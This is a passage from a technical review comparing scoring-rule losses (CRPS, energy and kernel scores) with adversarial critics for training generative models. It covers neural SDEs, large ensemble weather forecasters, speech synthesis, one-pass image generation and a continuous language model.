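| Two-time kernel score | 0.27 | 1.21 | 5.43 |

The rows differ in the number of updates, and the gap is wider per update. At 64 steps, one update took about 0.10 seconds with the two-time score, 0.46 with SDE-GAN and 0.59 with the signature score. Unlike on the pressure maps, the two-time score made each update faster here, because SDE-GAN's critic is a differential equation that the program must solve along every path. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) explains that, in general, a critic multiplies the computation needed to simulate the paths by the number of critic steps, while the signature kernel adds a term that grows with the square of the path's length. Which is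 faster therefore depends on the length, and in these runs the critic was already faster than the signature kernel at 256 steps.

At 256 steps, the signature kernel score failed every test at every time point. SDE-GAN also failed most of the tests, but it had a smaller gap between distributions than the signature kernel score in 8 of 10 cases. The two-time score had rejection rates of 6% to 27%. At 1,024 steps, its rates worsened to between 9% and 98%, and SDE-GAN had completed only a quarter of its training when it reached a 20-hour limit.

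In an experiment closer to forecasting, Zhang and colleagues trained on the first 80% of a record of energy prices and compared the generated paths with the last 20%. SDE-GAN failed 75% to 100% of the tests, while the generator trained with the signature kernel score failed 38% to 77% and the one trained with the two-time score failed 7% to 16%. These paths are still not forecasts in the sense used so far, because the generator does not receive the recent past as input. Issa and colleagues trained a conditional version, which receives 32 past values of the euro–dollar rate at 15-minute intervals and generates the next 16. They show that its ensembles often contain the real path, but they give no figures for this model and do not compare it with an adversarial one.

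The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, like the measures on the pressure maps, checks one variable at one time, so it cannot detect errors in dependence. Issa and colleagues examined dependence in some cases, with mixed results. Only the full signature score reproduced the negative correlation between the two exchange rates. All three methods did well on correlations within a path over time, and SDE-GAN was the closest at the shortest lag on geometric Brownian motion. The two-time score's guarantee does not cover the rough Bergomi model, which is not Markov. The two-time score still did well on the one-time tests for that model, but those tests would not detect a fault in the dependence.

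### Later and neighbouring work

Most later work builds on the results of these comparisons without repeating them. Dodson and Dutta avoid adversarial training for weather forecasts, citing instability and mode collapse. *HyperNSDE* (2026) uses the signature kernel score to generate patient histories without a critic. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, identifies stability and calibrated uncertainty in high dimensions as the major limitation of GAN forecasters, and presents the scoring-rule approach of Pacchiardi and colleagues as a way to address it. *NormFlowSDE* (2026) notes that training a neural SDE from samples alone, as both methods do, gives no usable formula for the probability of moving from one state to the next, which some methods of tracking a hidden state need.

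Researchers have also used scoring rules to train models for ensemble post-processing, the statistical correction of a physical model's ensemble, often at individual weather stations. *Generating ensembles of spatially-coherent in-situ forecasts using flow matching* (2025) describes a model by J. Chen and colleagues that appends noise to the input features and trains on the energy score. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy improved when several models, trained from different starting weights, each produced some of the ensemble members. Bihlo had used the same remedy for overconfident GANs. The 2025 paper proposes flow matching as an alternative, which gradually turns noise into a forecast, so the paper does not compare training on the energy score with training against a critic.

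Climate downscaling, a related task, adds local detail to a coarse climate simulation. In *EnScale*, Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues (2025) train a chain of five generators for central Europe, each on the energy score. The first corrects the coarse simulation on an 8 by 8 grid, and each of the other four doubles the resolution, ending at 128 by 128. They report using about a tenth of the computation of leading machine-learning downscalers. It is unclear how much of this saving comes from the loss, because EnScale also uses sparse layers, in which each new value depends only on nearby coarse values.

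## What do large weather forecasting systems use, and how well does it work?

A global weather map on a quarter-degree grid holds about 87 million values across all its variables and heights, compared with 2,048 in the pressure example. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have each built ensemble models at roughly this resolution. All three train them with versions of the CRPS and no critic. Earlier work used adversarial training on smaller tasks.

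### The adversarial forerunners

In 2021 Bihlo trained a GAN on four years of ERA5, ECMWF's gridded reconstruction of past weather, to forecast the next 24 hours over Europe. The model forecast pressure heights and temperature well but failed on rainfall. To produce an ensemble, Bihlo used Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a different random selection of the network's units for each member. Lang and colleagues list this ensemble among early machine-learned ensembles, which tended to have too little spread.

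Suman Ravuri and colleagues at DeepMind had more success in the same year forecasting rainfall over the United Kingdom up to 90 minutes ahead. Their generator predicts the next radar images from recent ones. One critic evaluates single images, which discourages blur, and the other evaluates whole sequences, which discourages rain that jumps or flickers. A further term in the loss pulls the average of several generated sequences towards the observed one. Training took a week on 16 cores of Google's AI chips (TPUs). More than 50 meteorologists ranked the generator's forecasts against those of two rival methods and put the generator first in 89% of cases. Neither rival was a generator trained on an energy or kernel score, so the result does not show whether adversarial training is better than training on those scores.

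### ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS

Lang and colleagues devised the almost fair CRPS for the AIFS-CRPS model. Two of them, Rilwan Adewoyin and Peter Dueben, had also worked with Pacchiardi on scoring-rule generators, and Dodson and Dutta describe ECMWF's training as an adaptation of that framework.

The network converts the weather maps into features on a coarser internal grid, processes them in 16 layers and converts the result back. Noise enters through the normalisation steps inside those layers. An ordinary network rescales its features to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then applies a learned scale and shift. In AIFS-CRPS the scale γ and shift b depend on noise z:

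new feature = γ(z) × (old feature − mean)/(standard deviation) + b(z).

The model draws separate noise for each point of its internal grid. The finer of its two versions, which has a resolution of about 30 km, draws noise at 40,320 points for each six-hour step.

The loss is a weighted average of the almost fair CRPS of each variable at each height and grid point. For variables above the surface, the weights are proportional to pressure, so the 50 hPa level counts a twentieth as much as the 1,000 hPa level. A model with limited capacity will therefore fit the upper levels less well. AIFS-CRPS was worse than ECMWF's physical ensemble at 100 hPa and higher altitudes. The problem was more pronounced in the finer-resolution version, which lacked the minimum weight of 0.2 used in the coarser one.

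The finer version trained for about seven days on 128 GPUs, or about 900 GPU-days. The coarser version, at 110 km, took about 260 GPU-days. Both trained first on single six-hour forecasts and later on sequences of up to twelve, with each forecast serving as input to the next.

Lang and colleagues compared 50-member ensemble forecasts from AIFS-CRPS and the physical model, which has a 9 km grid, for February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored 5% to 20% better than the physical model for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere. The finer version of AIFS-CRPS also did better for most surface variables. Its rainfall forecasts were better for about eight days but worse towards the end of the 15-day range, probably because the ensemble became too narrow.

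For the 500 hPa height outside the tropics, the ensemble's spread was instead too large, exceeding the typical error of its mean. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the starting conditions. In training, all members started from the same best estimate of the atmosphere, so the noise had to account for errors in both that estimate and the model. In the test, each member started from one of the perturbed states that ECMWF designed for its physical model, so uncertainty about the starting state was partly counted twice. In early tests, changing the size of the perturbations brought the spread closer to the error.

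ECMWF now runs an operational ensemble of this type, AIFS ENS, with 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed member. ECMWF introduced version 2 on 12 May 2026.

### Google DeepMind's FGN and WeatherNext

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents the functional generative network (FGN), the model behind Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. Noise again enters through the scale and shift of the normalisation steps, but there is far less of it. Each six-hour step uses just 32 random numbers, shared by every point on the globe.

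The loss is the fair CRPS with two ensemble members. It is computed separately for each place, height and variable and then combined in a weighted average, so no term compares one place with another.

FGN consists of four such networks, each with about 180 million weights and each producing a quarter of the ensemble. They are trained separately from different starting weights to represent uncertainty about the model itself, which a single network's noise may not cover. Training each network took about three days and 490 TPU-days, so all four needed nearly 2,000 TPU-days. Training was not perfectly stable, since one network produced some forecasts that broke down over successive steps, and Alet and colleagues had to train a replacement.

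Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023) reported that GenCast, Google DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, beat ECMWF's physical ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. In tests on 2023 weather, FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. The ratio of FGN's ensemble spread to the error of its ensemble mean stayed close to the ideal value of 1 throughout the 15-day forecasts.

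*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, September 2026) describes the successor to WeatherNext 2, a larger network that also takes in satellite images, issues a new forecast every hour and predicts surface variables on a 0.1-degree grid. It is still trained with the fair CRPS using two members. For upper-air variables, its medium-range CRPS is roughly 5% lower than that of WeatherNext 2, equivalent to about six hours of extra lead time. When tested against weather stations not used in training, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than the physical ensemble's at short lead times. Much of that gain came from training directly on station measurements, and no choice of loss would replace those data.

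WeatherNext 3 uses two separately trained networks instead of four. A network's forecasts come out too narrow even under a strictly proper score, because it fits its spread to its errors on the training data, and its errors on new data are larger. Rasp and colleagues therefore switch off a random selection of the network's units. During training, the two members share the same selection, so the noise still has to produce all the spread between them. In forecasting, each member draws its own selection, which widens the ensemble. WeatherNext 3's forecasts of the strength and size of tropical cyclones were still narrower than its predecessor's.

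### NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3

Boris Bonev and colleagues published FourCastNet 3 in 2025. Its noise consists of random fields on the sphere at several length scales, so the noise already has some spatial structure. The loss also scores spatial structure directly, by adding the CRPS of grid-point values to a form of the spectral score described earlier, the CRPS of the coefficients obtained by splitting each map into waves.

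The main stage of training used 16 members and ran for 78 hours on 1,024 GPUs, or about 3,300 GPU-days. Bonev and colleagues report that the model beats the physical ensemble, rivals GenCast and has well-calibrated spread. They also report that its maps keep a realistic amount of fine detail for up to 60 days. A 60-day forecast takes less than four minutes on one GPU.

### How can separate scores produce a coherent map?

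Shuffling FGN's ensemble members independently at every grid point would turn its forecast maps into noise without changing the expected loss. Even so, FGN produces maps with recognisable fronts and storms.

Alet and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of shared noise. Suppose, as a simplification, that the value at each place is a weighted sum of the 32 random numbers,

X_i = a_i·z, with a_i of length 1.

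Each X_i then has a standard normal distribution whatever the direction of a_i. If that is the true distribution at every place, any choice of directions gives the best possible CRPS. The correlation between places i and j is a_i·a_j, so the directions determine the whole joint structure, but they don't affect the loss.

The network's design has to keep forecasts for neighbouring places consistent. These places have similar weather, receive the same noise and are processed with the same weights, so the noise tends to shift their forecasts in similar directions. The network would produce speckle only if it turned tiny differences between neighbours into unrelated responses to the noise.

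A storm whose position is uncertain shows how this can lead to realistic weather. The forecast needs a wide spread where pressure changes steeply from place to place, and little spread where it is flat. Adding z times the local slope of the pressure map achieves this and also amounts to moving the storm east or west. Adding z times the absolute value of the slope would make pressure rise or fall on both sides of the storm together, but the distribution at each place would be the same, so both get the same CRPS. The first is the smoother function, so a network is likely to find it more easily. Alet and colleagues describe their own explanation as speculative and say that it guarantees nothing.

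There is good evidence that FGN produces coherent maps at the scales tested. It beat GenCast by 8.7% on the CRPS of forecasts averaged over regions between 120 and 3,828 km across, which depends on how errors at different places combine. It was 7.5% better when the maximum over each region was used instead of the average. It was also 4.8% better on wind speed, which combines two wind components that the loss scores separately. FGN's forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead, although part of that gain came from FGN's shorter time step.

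Training on successive steps may also discourage speckle, because a speckled map is a bad starting point for the next step, and a loss on later steps penalises it indirectly. This indirect penalty cannot be essential, though, because a smaller version of FGN trained only on single steps still generally beat GenCast on the regional averages.

AIFS-CRPS casts doubt on whether a model needs so few random numbers. It uses separate noise at thousands of points and a loss that scores each location separately, yet Lang and colleagues found realistic variability and no visible blurring. Shared weights and the exchange of information between locations may be enough to produce this result without the bottleneck. No one has isolated these causes by varying the amount of noise in an otherwise identical model.

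### Faults in the maps

Sharing only a few random numbers can also correlate forecast errors that should be almost independent, such as those in a six-hour forecast for Norway and New Zealand. In the weighted-sum example, the average squared correlation over all pairs of places is at least 1/32, so the root-mean-square correlation is at least about 0.18. A real network can weaken these correlations because it is not limited to weighted sums, and each new step uses 32 new random numbers, but the loss does not reward the network for doing so.

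WeatherNext 3 has this kind of fault. In its station forecasts, each member tends to be too warm or too cold over the whole globe, and the bias changes every six hours, when the model draws new noise. Rainfall and cloud cover had a similar problem during development. Rasp and colleagues added the CRPS of the global mean to the loss for these variables, at 0.3 times the usual weight, and this effectively removed the bias for some of them. They left the term out for the station forecasts because it made another fault worse.

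The other fault is a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the hexagonal mesh on which the network does its internal calculations. In FGN it appeared mainly in high-altitude humidity, which has a small weight in the loss. In WeatherNext 3 it is most severe in rainfall and station forecasts. Alet and colleagues suspect that the noise vector is slightly too short and forces false correlations between neighbours. Rasp and colleagues attribute the pattern to the loss, which lets the model "cheat" on the relations between places to improve its score at each one. The two explanations are compatible, because the network's design can produce a pattern that the loss does not prevent.

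However, they may not be complete, because the honeycomb remains visible in the mean of 64 rainfall forecasts. Averaging would shrink random patterns that differ between members to about an eighth of their size. Part of the honeycomb may therefore be a small error in the distribution at each place, which the CRPS does penalise, though weakly.

The station forecasts also jump between one six-hour block and the next, because each block uses a new draw of noise for all its hours and the model does not take its own station forecasts as input. The jumps do not change the CRPS of each hour. They matter for simulating heating demand over a whole night, but not for estimating the chance of frost at 6 a.m.

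Forecasts are more often reported to have too much fine detail than too little. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) note in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* that models trained on the CRPS can get the strength of the shortest waves wrong. FGN's maps do not blur over 15 days, but its 500 hPa height forecasts vary too much at wavelengths of around 100 km.

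An early version of AIFS-CRPS had the same problem in a growing form, and its pressure contours became wiggly after several days. The model computed each map as the previous map plus a change. To move a small feature, the change had to cancel it exactly at its old position, and slight errors left traces that built up. Lang and colleagues cured most of this by smoothing the previous map first:

next map = U(D(current map)) + f(current map).

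Here D reduces the map to a grid with a spacing of about 310 km, U expands it again and f is the network's output. The network now has to produce all the fine detail from scratch at every step. The loss function stayed the same, so the problem came at least partly from how the model built its forecasts.

### Diffusion models and the limits of a ranking

Diffusion models need many network passes to produce a forecast. For every 12 hours of weather, GenCast starts from a random map and refines it with 39 passes through its network. A 15-day forecast has 30 of these steps, so it takes 1,170 passes, while FGN needs 60. Each FGN pass takes more computation because its network is about three times as large, but FGN is still eight times as fast in practice.

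| System | Noise for one step | Members in training | Training compute | One 15-day forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-CRPS, 30 km | separate at 40,320 points | 2 | 900 GPU-days | 4 minutes, 1 GPU |
| FGN | 32 shared numbers | 2 | 1,960 TPU-days for four networks | under 1 minute, 1 TPU |
| WeatherNext 3 | one shared list | 2 | 5,000 TPU-days for two networks | 6.3 minutes, 4 TPUs |
| FourCastNet 3 | random fields at several scales | 16 | 3,300 GPU-days (main stage) | about 1 minute, 1 GPU |
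| GenCast | a random map | 1 | 160 TPU-days | 8 minutes, 1 TPU |

GenCast took the least chip time of these to train, at about five days on 32 TPUs. But the chips belong to different generations and the networks differ in size and resolution, so the table does not show that diffusion needs less training than the CRPS. Large models still take a lot of computing to train without a critic.

Nor does FGN's 6.5% lead over GenCast measure the effect of the loss. Alet and colleagues removed the other advantages to see what remained:

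| Version of FGN | Targets on which it beats GenCast | Average improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast's size and time step, one network, trained on single steps | over 90% | 2.7% |
| The same, trained on up to 8 successive steps | 99% | 4% |
| Full FGN | 99.9% | 6.5% |

Less than half of the lead remains when the models match in size, time step and number of networks. Training on successive steps is partly a benefit of one-pass generation, because differentiating through eight passes is far easier than differentiating through eight complete diffusion runs. A team measured the remaining 2.7% by comparing its new model with its old one, so some of it may reflect the team's accumulated experience.

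Comparisons between institutions are even harder to interpret. Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 against AIFS ENS version 2 from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 had a lower CRPS for every upper-air variable, by about 10% on average in the first week. Both systems train on a form of the CRPS, so the basic choice of loss cannot explain the gap. WeatherNext 3 has a finer grid for some variables and takes in satellite images directly. The test lasted only six weeks and compared each system with its own version of the observed weather, which noticeably affected the scores.

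Kossaifi and colleagues at NVIDIA built ATLAS, a framework that shrinks weather maps to a one-degree grid, forecasts the six-hour change on that grid and restores the detail with a second network. They trained the forecasting part in three ways: as a diffusion model, with a related method, stochastic interpolants, and on the CRPS. They report state-of-the-art skill with all three and conclude that a scalable general-purpose network matters more than a specialised training recipe. ATLAS has no adversarial version, although Ravuri, whose rainfall model had two critics, is one of the core contributors.

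### Training a diffusion model on a score

Diffusion needs many passes because its training uses squared error. The training program corrupts a real future map y with noise ε,

y_t = (1 − t)y + tε,

where t runs from 0 (the real map) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives y_t and the past and learns to recover y. Under squared error, its best answer is the average of all the futures that could have led to y_t. To generate a forecast, the sampler starts at t = 1 and moves a little way towards that average, and then the network computes a new one.

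When the outcome is equally likely to be −1 or +1, steps that are too large produce forecasts at values between them that never occur. At t = 1 the input contains no information about the outcome, so the network outputs 0. With a single step, the forecast is therefore always 0. With two steps, the sampler first moves halfway, to y_½ = ε/2, where the best prediction, and so the final forecast, is tanh(ε). Half of the forecasts then lie between −0.59 and +0.59.

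Valentin De Bortoli and colleagues proposed distributional diffusion in 2025 to avoid this. The network receives additional noise and returns a random sample of the possible futures instead of their average. Its loss is a generalised energy score,

E‖X − y‖^β − (λ/2) E‖X − X′‖^β,

where X and X′ are two of the network's answers for the same past and the same y_t. With λ = 1 this is half the energy score, and with λ = 0 and β = 2 it is the squared error of ordinary diffusion. In the example, a network trained with λ = 1 and β = 1 could return −1 or +1 with equal chance at t = 1, so one pass would be enough. More passes remain possible, and they can help when the network is imperfect.

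Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) applied the method to weather forecasting in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*. They set λ and β to 1 and applied the score to each value separately, which turns it into the CRPS. Ordinary CRPS training is then the special case in which t is always 1. At lower values of t, the network receives partial information about the future weather, which makes the task easier. Park and colleagues used these easier tasks mainly as extra training and still generated most forecasts in one pass.

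The experiments used a coarse grid with nine variables and four kinds of network, each trained with and without the extra tasks. The scores in the table are CRPS values divided by each variable's standard deviation.

| Network | 12 hours, CRPS only | Change with extra tasks | 3 days, CRPS only | Change with extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 0.0491 | −2.1% | 0.1839 | −11.5% |
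| U-Net | 0.0547 | −0.7% | 0.1759 | −4.1% |
| FGN design | 0.0581 | −0.8% | 0.1868 | −9.4% |
| FourCastNet 3 design | 0.0736 | −0.1% | 0.1915 | −8.1% |

When trained with CRPS alone, the networks that forecast three days in a single step began to overfit. Their scores on held-out years got worse while their training scores kept improving, and their ensembles became too narrow. The extra tasks reduced both the overfitting and the narrowness.

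However, the large gains from the extra tasks come with long forecast steps, where a forecaster would do better to use shorter ones. The FGN design scored 0.1420 at day three when trained on the ordinary CRPS in 12-hour steps, much better than the 0.1692 it scored with the extra tasks in a single three-day step. In 12-hour steps, the extra tasks improved the three-day score by only 0.1%.

The results on a finer grid with 84 variables were more encouraging. The extra tasks lowered the CRPS of MOSAIC, a model that forecasts in 24-hour steps, in 787 of 840 combinations of variable and lead time. For the 500 hPa height, the improvement shrank from about 3.5% at one day to 1.3% at ten days. Generating each step in two passes doubled the computation but raised the count only to 803. A second model, U-Cast, was trained with the extra tasks only in a brief final stage, and its gains were smaller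 but covered 82% of the combinations.

The extra tasks also made MOSAIC less sensitive to a change of data. Park and colleagues trained it on ERA5 and then ran it from ECMWF's operational analyses without retraining. The version with the extra tasks beat the physical ensemble in 87% of 190 comparisons, compared with 58% for the ordinary version.

The two-pass version has weaker theoretical support than the energy score of whole maps. Park and colleagues prove that any number of passes gives the correct forecast distribution if the network has learned the joint distribution of all values at every t. Scoring each value separately ensures only that the individual distributions are right, so the proof applies only if the network also learns how the values vary together without being scored on it. FGN relies on the same assumption.

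Their experiments also show that we can learn little about losses by ranking finished systems. At 12 hours, with the same data and the same CRPS loss, the weakest of the four designs scored 50% worse than the strongest. Changing the loss changed no design's score by more than about 2%.

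## When is an adversarial loss, alone or combined with a score, still worth its cost?

A critic helps most where no simple distance between two outputs matches the difference a user notices. Two photographs of the same lawn on a windy day differ in nearly every pixel, yet both are good pictures of grass. Their average is closer to each photograph than the photographs are to each other, but it looks blurred. The energy score of the pixels is strictly proper, so a perfect generator would still get the grass right, but a limited generator improves its score only a little by doing so. A critic can learn that blades of grass have sharp edges and penalize blur.

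Whether an adversarial loss is worthwhile also depends on what the user needs. A flood forecaster needs probabilities, and therefore a calibrated ensemble. A text-to-speech user needs only one recording that sounds human, so it matters little if an adversarial generator produces too narrow a range of readings.

*Adversarial Flow Models* gives some evidence that a learned critic can train a better generator than a fixed distance such as squared error. Its one-pass generator reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID, lower is better) of 3.98 on 256-pixel ImageNet images. A network of the same design, trained with squared error to remove noise gradually, reached 8.30 with 250 passes. Neither used guidance, a common technique that trades variety for quality. The paper suggests that squared error treats all differences between images alike, while a critic responds to the ones that make an image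 unrealistic. It also suggests that its adversarial loss is less sensitive to outliers, so part of the gain may come from neglecting unusual images.

### Speech with a score, a critic and both

Raw distance is a particularly bad guide to sound. A pure tone and the same tone shifted by half a cycle sound identical, but every number in one recording is the negative of the number in the other. Gritsenko, Salimans and colleagues (2020), in *A Spectral Energy Distance for Parallel Speech Synthesis*, therefore compared spectrograms, which list how strong each frequency is in each short window of a recording. Their distance between two recordings is

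d(x, y) = Σ (‖s(x) − s(y)‖₁ + α‖log s(x) − log s(y)‖₂), summed over windows and window lengths,

where s(x) is the list of strengths in one window. The first term adds up absolute differences, and the second is the ordinary distance between logarithms, which gives quiet sounds more influence. The six window lengths run from 64 to 2,048 samples, and the weight α grows with the length to keep the terms in balance.

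For each recorded sentence y, the generator produces two versions, x and x′, and the loss is 2d(x, y) − d(x, x′). This is an energy score with a different distance, so one recording of each sentence is enough. The loss is proper for the sound but strictly proper only for the individual spectrogram windows, because it doesn't measure how they depend on one another.

Gritsenko and colleagues trained nearly identical generators with this score alone, with critics alone, and with both, on 44.6 hours of speech from one voice actor. Listeners rated naturalness from 1 to 5, with a margin of error of about 0.06. The last column shows the distance between generated speech and real speech with the same text and pitch, measured using the features of a speech-recognition network.

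| Training | Listener rating | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral distance without the pair term | 3.00 | 0.048 |
| Spectral energy score | 4.03 | 0.038 |
| Critics only | 4.16 | 0.077 |
| Energy score and critics | 4.25 | 0.040 |
| Natural speech | 4.41 | – |

The pair term, −d(x, x′), raised the rating by a full point, even though listeners heard one version at a time. Speech from the generator trained without it sounded metallic. Without the pair term, training pulls every version towards the centre of the possible recordings, and in many dimensions the centre is not a typical recording. For example, a vector of 100 independent standard normal numbers has a length of about 10, while the centre of their distribution has length zero.

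Adding critics to the energy score raised the listeners' rating by 0.22, well beyond the margin of error. The combination scored only 0.09 higher than critics alone. Adding critics to the energy score did not improve the feature distance, so that metric did not capture whatever the listeners preferred.

The critics in the combined system received the sound but not the text. They checked whether the result resembled speech, while the energy score checked whether it suited the sentence. Adding critics that also received the text did not improve the result further (4.24). The same division would suit forecasting, because a critic that receives maps without their past does not need more than one outcome for the same past, and the score still compares the members of each ensemble.

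A critic also helped more when the distance was poor. With a single window length of 512 samples, critics raised the rating from 2.89 to 3.96, but with all six lengths they raised it only from 4.06 to 4.25. Using all six lengths without critics had already given much of the improvement that critics gave with a single length.

The adversarial loss brought its usual instability. A faster generator, which took about half as long per update, earned a rating of 4.10 with the energy score but did not train stably with critics. The first attempt to reproduce the critics-only system diverged, and that system's results depended surprisingly strongly on a small detail in the critics' first layers. Speech synthesis has advanced since 2020, but few other studies compare a score, a critic and their combination so directly.

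### Adversarial post-training for images and video

Large image and video generators now rarely start adversarial training from random weights. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* starts from a diffusion model with 8 billion weights that needs 25 passes to produce a good sample. Squared-error training first trains a copy to reproduce the result in one pass, but the output is very blurry. Adversarial training against real images and videos then sharpens it. The critic also starts from the diffusion model and adds another 8 billion weights. Without a penalty on the critic's sensitivity to small changes, the critic's loss soon fell to zero and the generator produced images of flat colour.

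Human raters compared the one-pass version with the original 25-pass model on a scale from −100% (they never preferred the one-pass version) to +100% (they always did).

| One-pass output | Visual fidelity | Correct structure | Match to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | +37.2% | −13.1% | −8.1% |
| Video | +10.4% | −38.5% | – |

Fidelity covers texture, colour and realism, while structure covers whether objects and bodies have the right shape. The gain in fidelity came largely from correcting overexposed colours that guidance had caused in the original model. The paper's tentative explanation for the loss of structure is that a one-pass generator lacks the capacity to switch sharply between different kinds of image. For weather maps, losing structure to gain fidelity would not be worthwhile, because crisp detail makes a misplaced front look more credible.

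Training was short but needed a lot of hardware. The image stage used 128 to 256 H100 processors for 350 generator updates, after which quality began to decline. The video stage used 1,024 processors for 300 updates. The resulting model can generate a two-second high-definition video on one processor in about two seconds, not counting the final decoding into pixels. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several later video systems that use adversarial losses in this way, including one that generates video frame by frame for live streaming.

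Training from scratch remains harder. *Adversarial Flow Models* attributes part of the difficulty to the adversarial loss not determining which noise vector should produce which image, so the generator can keep changing the assignment. The paper adds a penalty on the squared distance between the noise and the image made from it. Without this penalty, training a standard transformer diverged, and the FID was above 170 after 20 epochs, compared with 54 at the best setting. The penalty also has to decrease during training, because it pulls the generator towards returning its noise unchanged. After 100 epochs, the FID was 29.4 with a constant penalty and 8.5 with a decreasing one.

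The energy score also leaves open which noise is assigned to which output, yet training on it does not require such a penalty, so this ambiguity probably causes harm only when combined with a critic that keeps changing. The full-sized adversarial flow model reached an FID of 2.38 with guidance. This was 15% lower than the FID of AlphaFlow, a one-pass model trained without a critic, but training took 1.88 times as much computation.

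### One-pass images without a critic

In 2026 critic-free methods overtook these results. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, pass real and generated images through a frozen, pretrained network and compare them by its features. For each generated image x, they compute a desired change

V(x) = (weighted mean of real images) − (weighted mean of generated images),

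where each weight is exp(−distance from x/τ), rescaled so that the weights in each mean add up to 1. They then train the generator to output x + V(x) in place of x. As with the energy score, real samples attract and generated samples repel.

| One-pass generator | Other network used in training | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial flow, standard depth | trained critic | 2.38 |
| StyleGAN-XL | trained critic | 2.30 |
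| Adversarial flow, 112 layers | trained critic | 1.94 |
| Drifting, output in pixels | frozen encoder | 1.61 |
| Drifting, output in a compressed form | frozen encoder | 1.54 |

The pixel version of Drifting also needs only 87 billion operations to generate an image, compared with 1,574 billion for StyleGAN-XL. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) then lowered the FID to 1.29 with the same generator design and frozen encoder.

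The frozen features account for most of the improvement over older kernel methods. In Deng and colleagues' setting, the original moment matching network had an FID of 214.6. Comparing features at several scales cut this to 18.61, and their other changes cut it to 8.46 before longer training. They could not make drifting work on ImageNet without an encoder. On robot control, where the outputs are much smaller, drifting worked on the raw values and roughly matched a diffusion model that used 100 passes.

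Drifting does not transfer directly to forecasting, because its weighted means need several real examples for each condition. The FID was 8.46 with 64 real images per class in each update and 20.43 with one. A single example always has a rescaled weight of 1, however far it is from x, so the real mean is that example. If −1 and +1 are equally likely outcomes for the same past, the average attraction is towards 0, as under squared error. A member at +1 surrounded by other members at +1 therefore drifts towards 0 even when the generator is already correct.

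A proper score would not do this, but drifting is not derived from one. Deng and colleagues specify the movement directly, without requiring it to reduce any measure of distance, and no one has proved that zero movement always implies the right distribution. The title of *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (2026) makes a related point, since a non-conservative field is not the gradient of any function.

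Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, returned to the ordinary squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel. They generated 5,120 images per update and compared them with a compressed summary of all 1.28 million training images. Their main finding is that training against frozen features can leave visible faults in the images. When they trained against a single strong encoder, the generator's distance from real images under that encoder fell from 1.81 to 1.01, where 1 is the value for fresh real images. Some images became very realistic, but a generated typewriter still had an impossible arrangement of keys. A critic could have adapted to such a fault, whereas the frozen encoder no longer provided a useful training signal.

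They therefore train against ten encoders and give more weight to those on which the generator is furthest from real images. On a measure that averages 14 encoders, where real images again score 1, the resulting generator scored 1.30, compared with 2.05 for the best earlier one-pass model. On the four encoders not used in training, it scored 1.54, compared with 1.98 for the earlier model, so the improvement carried over, though not fully. The drifting model scored 5.93 on the 14-encoder measure, worse than a 250-pass model with a higher (worse) FID. FID relies on one encoder, so FID rankings, including those in the table above, should be read with caution.

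Feng and colleagues also compared their method with an adversarial one, DMD2, on the same starting model, which is rarely done. The starting model, FLUX.2 klein, turns text into images in four passes. DMD2 combines a critic with imitation of the original model. GenEval measures how often the image contains what the text describes, and PickScore predicts which images people prefer. Higher scores are better on both.

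| Version | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Original, four passes | 0.794 | 22.58 |
| DMD2, one pass | 0.804 | 22.36 |
| MMD on frozen features, one pass | 0.826 | 22.76 |

The MMD version took about 90 GPU-hours on H200s. Feng and colleagues selected its reference images from the original model's outputs, partly by PickScore and partly by GenEval's own checks, so some of its lead may come from the choice of images rather than the loss.

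To keep images faithful to their captions, they matched the joint distribution of caption and image features, which pulls each generated image toward reference images with similar captions. A weather version would use outcomes from days with similar preceding weather, but because it pools different days, it could again fail to detect a generator whose output doesn't depend on its noise input.

### Text from an energy score

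Language models normally assign a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, so they can be trained by maximum likelihood. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave up maximum likelihood for speed in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*. Their model, CALM, compresses every four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers and predicts the next vector, which cuts generation steps by a factor of four. The possible vectors can't be listed, so the model can't give each one a probability. Instead, a small output network, the head, turns noise and the main network's summary of the preceding text into a sampled vector.

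The head trains on the energy score with power 1 because this allows it to produce a vector in one pass. At each step it draws 8 vectors and compares them with 100 target vectors, all of which represent the same recorded continuation of the text. The compression network represents each group of tokens as a narrow distribution over vectors, and the targets are sampled from the distribution for that continuation.

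Shao and colleagues measured quality with BrierLM, which is based on the Brier score with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Two samples, x₁ and x₂, are enough to estimate the underlying score. The estimate adds 1 for each sample that equals the real text y and subtracts 1 if the samples equal each other. BrierLM combines the results for sequences of one to four tokens.

| Samples from the head | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
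|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrierLM | 4.37 | 4.53 | 4.70 | 4.72 |
| Relative training cost | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

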